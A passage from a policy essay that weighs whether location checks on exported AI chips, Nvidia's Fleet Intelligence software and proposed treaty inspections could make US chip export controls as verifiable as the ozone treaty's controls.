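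It is fair to call pings "untested" against an owner who is trying to cheat, since nobody has published a large trial, but the June amendment also allows inspections and inventories, which have been tested. It is harder to call the amendment "infeasible", because it requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law. The industry's objection applied better to the 2025 bill, which had a 180-day deadline and a single requirement to verify location.

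The satellite example is a more serious problem for the sponsors because it shows that export rules can create a market for competitors. A buyer in Riyadh or Jakarta may dislike a chip whose location is reported to Washington. But the 1998 law made satellites much harder to sell, whereas the Chip Security Act does not change who may buy a chip. The AI Overwatch Act is a closer parallel because it would block sales.

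The former congressman also points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. American companies cannot freely sell their best chips there, so this growth is weak evidence of how buyers elsewhere would react to location checks. A foreign data centre company choosing Huawei over Nvidia and giving monitoring as the reason would be better evidence.

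### China's complaint about back doors

China objected to chip tracking before any American law required it. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, Nvidia's chip for Chinese customers. A back door is a hidden feature that lets an outsider spy on or control a device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors.

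A ping gives the sender no control over the chip, so it is not a back door in this sense. But Nvidia writes the firmware, so Chinese officials would have trouble confirming that it did nothing except answer pings. The 2025 bill also gave them some reason for suspicion, because it ordered a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work.

The complaint probably matters more outside China than inside it. Washington already limits what China can buy, and the Chinese government prefers that companies use domestic chips anyway. Data centres in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia can choose which chips to buy, and some of their governments also worry about American control over equipment they depend on. The June amendment's clause on kill switches may reassure them, but a firm ban would do more.

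### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia began offering its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers could choose whether to use it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an Italian article, explains how it works. The customer installs a small program on each server, which collects telemetry (the machine's readings of its own condition) and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program can read this data but not change anything, and it is open source, so customers can inspect what it does.

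The software uses telemetry and message delays to judge whether chips are at their authorized locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, it also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. The software works on the older Hopper chips, such as the H100, but TecnoAndroid does not list attestation for them. Without attestation, a dishonest owner could more easily report a chip that is not there. Nvidia could probably add this check for Hopper chips, since the H100 supports attestation.

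On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement applies to some of these providers, which would use the software to show Commerce Department auditors what chips they have and where. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The software is free, as Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, so providers have little reason to refuse it because of cost.

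Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. By its chief executive's count, the company had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The 100,000 would be about 1.4 per cent of that total, or about 1 per cent if Nvidia counts each Blackwell as two GPUs, as it has done before. Sales since then would lower both figures. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs.

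The new requirement will raise the total, but Nvidia has not given a starting date. It also has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalty a customer would face, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a customer that does not comply, which would hurt a growing cloud company but not a shell company that planned to buy once and disappear.

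A buyer that does not rent out computing power may not count as a neocloud. Many smuggled chips also pass through small resellers that never switch them on. If Nvidia compared the chips reporting to Fleet Intelligence with its sales records, it could at least see which neoclouds had bought many more chips than they were running. But Nvidia does not always know the final buyer.

The announcement weakens the industry's case against the Chip Security Act. Nvidia belonged to the group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, as Eastland points out, and it was now promoting its own tracking tool. Nvidia can no longer easily argue that location checks can't be done on chips in ordinary commercial use. It can still consistently support a voluntary tool and oppose a legal mandate, since it can change or drop the tool when it likes.

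### What the Senate hearing added

Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Much of the questioning concerned his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive reportedly linked to Chinese intelligence. He said he had given her no sensitive information and did not believe she was a spy. Beijing had already called the espionage allegations unfounded.

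Nvidia had earlier claimed there was no evidence of diversion. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026), Huang told the senators he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, and that there were "sources of leakages" on the way to customers. He said the smuggling happened several sales away from Nvidia, with "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips and was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating.

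Huang said that computers often sit in their boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. When Nvidia tried to inspect shipments to Megaspeed, Megaspeed blocked some of the checks, and Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed, in the summer of 2025 according to the Los Angeles Times, although Huang had known of a federal investigation into the company since some time in 2024.

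Neither pings nor Fleet Intelligence can locate a server that is still in its box. Suppose a data centre in Johor receives 1,000 servers on 1 March and plans to switch them on by 1 June. For three months, the only remote evidence that they are there would be paperwork or cameras. A smuggler could fly them to Shenzhen in the first week and blame construction delays for the missing signals. To prevent this, the Commerce Department would have to require an inspection soon after delivery or set a date by which every chip must respond to its first ping. The June amendment would allow both measures but does not specify either.

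The hearings also covered who at Nvidia was responsible for compliance. Lawmakers said that Huang had told them in a closed interview that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export controls, but that Teter told them he was not. Nvidia had announced a new post of chief compliance officer on 30 November, the day before Huang's interview, and its board has set up a committee on export controls. The June amendment would accept a statement from some firms that all their chips are accounted for, but such a statement gives little assurance if nobody at the company is clearly responsible for checking.

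In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) also conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership between industry and government. This was closer to the supporters' position than Nvidia's earlier position, but he did not endorse the Chip Security Act in the statement.

### Who is using the chips

At the same hearing, Scott complained that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses this by requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries. Nvidia says it will apply the rule worldwide. It also supports legislation to give the rule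 a clear legal basis, which would settle doubts about BIS's authority to issue it.

The AI Overwatch Act would partly control remote use of chips. The Korea Times reports that the White House added provisions aimed at Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. If the act passes with the defence bill, Congress will have approved controls on remote use and checks on chip location at the same time, but the location checks would do little to enforce the controls.

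Suppose a Malaysian company runs two linked data centres and rents 300 chips at each to customers headquartered in China. At 21,000 TPP a chip, each site provides 6.3 million TPP, below the rule's threshold of 12 million, but together they provide 12.6 million. All 600 chips could answer every ping on time from Malaysia. An investigator would find the violation in the company's contracts, bills and customer identity checks, but only if the customers had been truthful about who owned them.

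The June amendment seems to have been written with the problem in mind, since it would first have the department study ways to verify whether anyone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip. But the requirement that follows, for a security mechanism on exported chips, covers only diversion.

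## Whether location checks would make chip controls as verifiable as ozone controls

Location checks would tell BIS more about exported chips than it knows now. They would make the chip controls as verifiable as the ozone treaty only if five things were true:

1. Someone knows how many controlled chips exist.
2. Two parties with separate interests record every transfer of a chip.
3. Where the records are wrong or missing, physical evidence shows the breach.
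4. Evidence of a breach reaches someone who can put it right.
5. The limit applies to something that an inspector can check.

The ozone treaty does not fully meet these conditions either. For example, nobody knows how much CFC-11 the illegal factories made. The fair test is whether chip controls with location checks would meet the conditions about as well as the treaty does.

Doing well on one condition does not make up for doing badly on another, because people who want to break a rule look for the easiest way. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper about a possible future treaty, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reason that the chance of catching a violator is roughly the chance at the system's weakest point. If BIS would catch nine in ten attempts to smuggle chips into Shenzhen but only one in ten attempts to rent them abroad under a false name, a Chinese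 company that knew this would rent them.

### How many chips exist

Chips are easier to count at the source than CFCs. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors could work out a factory's maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines.

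A known total limits how much anyone can hide. If Nvidia has sold a million chips of some model and owners can account for 950,000, at most 50,000 have been diverted. Scientists could not make this calculation for CFC-11 because they did not know the total produced.

The sum works only if the total includes every chip, and Harack and colleagues concede that secret chip production would make the sum misleading. China already makes AI chips that no outside body counts, and estimates of their number are rough.

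The US controls limit where American-designed chips go, not what China makes. Nvidia and AMD know how many of those chips they have sold, so BIS could get the total by requiring them to report it. A treaty that also covered Chinese chips would need an estimate of secret production. Harack and colleagues think a rough estimate is possible, because the money and engineers that a country puts into its known factories are not available for hidden ones.

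### Who records each transfer

Under the Protocol's formula, exports lower a country's consumption and imports raise it, so an exporting government might be tempted to overstate a shipment and an importing government to understate it. If China reports selling Kenya 500 tonnes and Kenya reports buying 500, neither government had an obvious reason to help the other invent the figure.

Chip resellers and the smugglers who buy from them have no such conflict, because both profit from the same false invoice. A second, matching invoice therefore adds little evidence. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

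Regulators could enlist parties that don't share the profit, such as banks. Wasil and colleagues propose that governments require banks to flag large purchases of AI hardware, and then compare the payments with customs data. They cite a case from the early 2010s in which a bank's report of suspicious payments exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Smugglers can respond by paying through shell companies, as some allegedly already do.

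Pinging a chip creates a record that neither the seller nor the buyer writes, because only the holder of the chip's secret key can produce the reply. This is the best reason for combining timed checks with a chip registry, as IAPS recommends. If a chip registered in Johor answers a nearby server fast enough, an official can be confident it is not in China without reading any reseller's paperwork.

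Location checks would therefore largely replace the missing second record of where chips go, but they would not record a change of owner.

### What physical evidence can show

The illegal CFC-11 showed up in air samples although its makers had declared nothing. Smuggled chips release no gas, but a data centre uses a lot of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat.

Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for large cooling units and the heat a data centre gives off. Commercial satellites can make out objects less than a metre across, so they could show the cooling units, and infrared cameras could detect the heat. If an analyst also knew how much electricity reached the building, from a grid meter or from spying, she could estimate how much computing its chips had done. Economists have used electricity figures in a similar way to question China's reported growth.

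Baker and colleagues list ways to evade each method. A government could build the data centre underground, pump its heat into a large body of water, or put it inside a power plant. They therefore treat satellite images only as a supplement to other evidence. They add that hiding a site creates other risks for the violator. To build an underwater data centre, for example, a government would probably have to hire one of the few companies that have built one, and the company's staff might reveal the project.

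These studies concern a hypothetical treaty that limits data centres or AI training, under which a large undeclared site would itself be suspicious. Under the US export controls, a large data centre in Shenzhen does not by itself show a breach, because its owner may be running Chinese chips, H20s or licensed H200s, and a satellite image cannot distinguish them from smuggled Blackwells. By contrast, evidence of new large-scale CFC-11 production was evidence of a breach.

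Images and power readings would be more useful in the country where the chips are supposed to be. The servers in the Super Micro case would have needed roughly 100 megawatts. If the buyer's sites had been drawing 10 megawatts, most of the chips could not have been running there, though the reading would not have shown where they were.

Scientists can sample the air without the polluter's cooperation, but they cannot use the samples to prove that a particular country has complied. A location ping can confirm that a particular chip is where it is allowed to be, but only if its owner leaves it switched on and connected. Gas from a leaking cylinder enters the air even if nobody declared it, whereas a smuggled chip kept offline leaves no trace that would identify it from a distance.

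| Evidence | Does it need the owner's help? | What it can show | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air measurements | No | A rise in emissions and, in some regions, roughly where | Small releases, leaks from lawful plants, a lack of stations |
| Satellite images | No | A large data centre | Hidden sites, many small sites |
| Power use | Not always | Roughly how much computing a site does | A site inside a power plant |
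| Pings | Yes | A particular chip within a certain distance | Switching off the chip, copying its key |

The most serious technical doubt about pings may be whether the key is secure. Baker and colleagues call the record of security features built into chips "mixed at best", and mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break one of Intel's in 2020. Nvidia's Hopper chips have a confidential-computing feature, which keeps data secret while a chip processes it and also relies on a key inside the chip. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design this feature to resist sophisticated physical attacks. A smuggler who extracted such keys could set up a computer in Johor to answer pings meant for chips in Shenzhen.

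To fake location checks, a smuggler would have to extract the key from every chip he moved, and the deception would fail as soon as an inspector asked to see ten of the chips. Combining a ping network with a few surprise visits is therefore much harder to beat than using either alone. Location checks would also be faster than the tracing of CFC-11. Scientists needed about six years to trace the extra emissions to a region, while a landmark server could detect within a day that 400 chips had stopped answering.

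People can fill some of the remaining gaps in both regimes. Investigators on the ground, not instruments, identified the industry that was using the illegal CFC-11. Wasil and colleagues describe how the US Securities and Exchange Commission rewards people who report financial crimes with 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. On those terms, a warehouse worker whose tip led to a $100 million fine for chip smuggling would receive at least $10 million.

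### Who can put a breach right

When the Ozone Secretariat finds that a country is over its limit, it writes to that country's government, which has promised to keep to the limit and has the power to do so. The government can correct a mistaken figure, refuse an import licence or close a factory. China disputed the scientists' findings about CFC-11, but it still closed some of the illegal production sites.

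If BIS learned that 500 restricted servers were in a Shenzhen data centre, it could not send anyone to collect them. China has not accepted the American controls, and its law allows dealers to resell the chips. China's government would also have little reason to help, since the controls are aimed at Chinese companies and armed forces.

BIS would have trouble following up even in friendlier countries. Transformer says the agency's limited resources have made cracking down on smuggling "almost impossible". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the grey market is growing faster than the regulators meant to contain it. Location checks would give the agency more leads, and each would need an investigator. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, raises the broader question of whether technical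 controls built into chips can replace enforcement by institutions.

It would be unfair to judge chip controls by whether they recover smuggled chips, since nobody can take CFC-11 out of the air either. In both regimes, correcting a breach mostly means preventing the next one, which does not require China's consent. BIS can refuse further licences to the reseller that lost the 500 servers, Nvidia can stop supplying it, and Malaysia can seize the next shipment under its own permit rules. Chips also wear out, so a smuggler's customers need new ones every few years.

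These measures are weaker than closing a factory because a reseller can start again under a new name, and because each measure depends on a company or government outside China choosing to act. The ozone treaty has a clear advantage here with governments that want to comply, but a much smaller one with North Korea, which reports its own figures and rejects the penalty.

### A permitted place and a barred user

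The ozone limits apply to national totals, which the Secretariat calculates from figures that governments report. The chip controls restrict both places and users, but a location check covers only places. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a graphics processor in Singapore, which would respond to a ping in the same way whether it was running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

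Much of the computing power available to Chinese companies may be in data centres abroad. By ChinaTalk's rough, unofficial estimates, about 1 million of their 2.8 million H100-equivalents were abroad and about 452,000 were smuggled. On these figures, perfect location checks would have exposed the smuggled chips, about 16 per cent of the total, but would not have affected the 36 per cent that Chinese companies were using abroad.

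Some rented computing power is lawful, so not all of the million is a breach. BIS would need customer records to enforce its remote-access rule against the unlawful rentals.

Location checks still help investigators find the right records. BIS cannot ask a data centre for its customer list if it does not know that the data centre has controlled chips. If location checks show 5,000 chips at a company in Johor that has only 20 employees and said it would use the chips itself, an investigator has good reason to ask who its customers are. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, since they are likely to notice a violation before an outside inspector does. A company that failed to report an obvious violation would come under suspicion.

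Researchers have also proposed ways of checking what chips are doing. Devices on the network cables could record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and power sensors could show whether the chips were working harder than their reported use would require. Baker and colleagues say that most of this technology needs more development before states could rely on it. Even if it worked, an inspector might learn that a data centre had trained a large language model in March without learning that a company in Beijing had ordered it.

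The ozone treaty has a similar gap in its feedstock exemption, which also depends on what a buyer does with the goods. This has not ruined the treaty, partly because most feedstock goes to a small number of chemical plants with a lawful need for it. By contrast, a company that rents out chips can take on a new customer every day.

The United States could make its chip rule easier to verify by changing what it limits. The Montreal Protocol limits production and consumption, although the harm comes from emissions, which are harder to measure country by country. A similar chip rule would cap the number of advanced chips in each country, regardless of who used them. Inspectors could check the cap with a registry, location pings and site visits. But the cap would treat a Malaysian hospital the same as a front company for a Chinese weapons laboratory, and the purpose of the controls is to keep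 chips from the laboratory.

### 100,000 chips and a ping

Suppose export records show that a country in Southeast Asia has received 100,000 controlled chips. Their owners have enrolled 90,000 of them, which means the chips' keys are in the registry and their firmware can answer a ping. BIS pings all 90,000 from a landmark server in the country, and 88,000 answer quickly enough to show that they are not in China. That leaves 12,000 chips unaccounted for, of which 10,000 were never enrolled and 2,000 did not answer in time.

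BIS can conclude that at most 12,000 of the 100,000 chips are in China, provided that the export records are right and nobody has copied the keys. Before the check, all 100,000 could have been there. The check does not establish that any of the 12,000 have gone to China.

The 2,000 failures are weak evidence of smuggling. Harack and colleagues warn that AI chips often need maintenance or stop working, so losing contact with one is not reliable evidence of tampering. If slow networks and faults caused 5 per cent of honest owners' chips to fail the test, BIS should expect about 4,500 failures among 90,000 chips, more than twice the number it got.

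Here too, the pattern of missing responses would be more informative than the total. If 1,500 of the unresponsive chips belonged to one data centre and all stopped responding in the same week, the operator might have had a power failure or sold them.

The 10,000 unenrolled chips deserve more attention, because a smuggler would have no reason to enrol them. But many could still be in their boxes, in air-gapped data centres, or in another country after a lawful resale. BIS could first sort them by buyer. A university that had not yet enrolled 200 chips would worry BIS less than a trading company that had bought 6,000 and enrolled none.

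BIS could then draw 100 chips at random from the 12,000 and ask to see them. If the owners could produce only 90, about 10 per cent of the group, or roughly 1,200 chips, would be missing. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 500 to 1,900. For such unclear cases, Baker and colleagues set out a sequence of responses, from a request for clarification through focused investigations and more intrusive checks to temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. Only the first steps would be reasonable on the morning of the ping, but a company's failure to produce its chips would justify the later ones.

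Under the ozone controls, the same country reports importing 1,000 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs, with no production or exports, against a limit of 1,100. Its suppliers report selling it the same amount. The reports match and the country is within its limit, so the Secretariat has nothing to ask about.

Suppose the country also has a hidden factory that makes 300 ODP-tonnes a year and sells all of it to local refrigeration companies. True consumption is then 1,300 ODP-tonnes, well over the limit, but every reported figure stays the same. The country's figures still match its suppliers' figures, and the extra emissions would probably be too small for atmospheric scientists to notice.

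The chip account is more useful to the regulator than the ozone account, even though its 12,000 unexplained chips make it look worse. She knows which chips they are and who bought them, whereas a hidden factory leaves no entry in the ozone account for an official to follow up.

The chip account would also be incomplete. If smugglers brought another 5,000 chips into the country from a neighbour, these would not be among the 100,000, and BIS could not detect them by pinging. BIS also could not tell from the 88,000 good replies how many of those chips were doing work for barred customers.

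### States declaring chips to one another

Harack, Baker, Wasil and their colleagues describe arrangements in which governments would agree on rules for AI and check one another's compliance. In Baker's version, anyone who owned or used a cluster with the power of thousands of high-end chips would have to declare it, though smaller owners could be exempt. An inspection body would track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, to check that nobody was collecting them in an undeclared data centre.

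Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors compare the identifiers on a data centre's chips with the declared inventory. They also suggest short-notice visits when one government suspects another of a violation, which the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which they also cite as a precedent, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year.

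Such an agreement could borrow its accounts from Article 7. Each government would report once a year how many advanced chips its factories had made and how many it had imported, exported and destroyed. It would name the countries it traded with, so that others could compare their figures, and it could correct its own mistakes. Because chips last for years, the return would also need a figure for stock:

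Stock at year end = stock at start + production + imports − exports − chips destroyed

A country that began the year with 500,000 chips, made none, imported 200,000, exported 50,000 and destroyed 30,000 should have 620,000 left. Inspectors could test this figure by checking chips at random, whereas the Protocol provides no way to inspect a consumption figure.

The agreement would help most where location checks are weakest. A government that had accepted the rules could not dismiss 12,000 unexplained chips as an American problem. It could send its own police to look for them and order its data centres to disclose their customers. Hidden sites would remain a problem, as hidden factories are for the Protocol, so Harack and colleagues expect governments to use their intelligence agencies to look for what others had left out.

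Governments would have serious reasons to refuse location checks. If armed forces come to depend on AI, they will not want a rival to know where their chips are, since an enemy could bomb the buildings or attack their networks. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Harack and colleagues propose sealed, movable data centres that inspectors could monitor without knowing where they were, but this would mean giving up the location check.

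Inspections could also reveal commercial secrets, such as a company's training methods. Harack and colleagues say this risk is one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system. Wasil and colleagues expect some governments to see inspections as an intrusion on their sovereignty, and to accept them only if they feared AI more than they distrusted one another.

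The United States would also have to give up its current power to write the chip rules alone and change them in a day. Most of the world's AI computing power is on its territory, so American companies would have more to declare than those of any other country.

Harack and colleagues note that, on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never accepted significant limits on an important military technology that had no substitute. Companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and richer countries paid for poorer ones to switch. Nobody can offer China a substitute for advanced computing power, but a treaty could offer it access to American chips in return for declarations and inspections, much as the Protocol reserves trade in controlled substances for its members.

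Harack and colleagues think states could use today's methods to verify an agreement to share chips, if the supplier could tolerate the remaining risk of misuse. They judge that rules on what data centres compute can't be verified now but could be after five years of serious effort. The United States restricts its best chips because it does not think the risk of misuse in China is tolerable, so an exchange of chips for inspections would probably have to wait until those rules can be verified.
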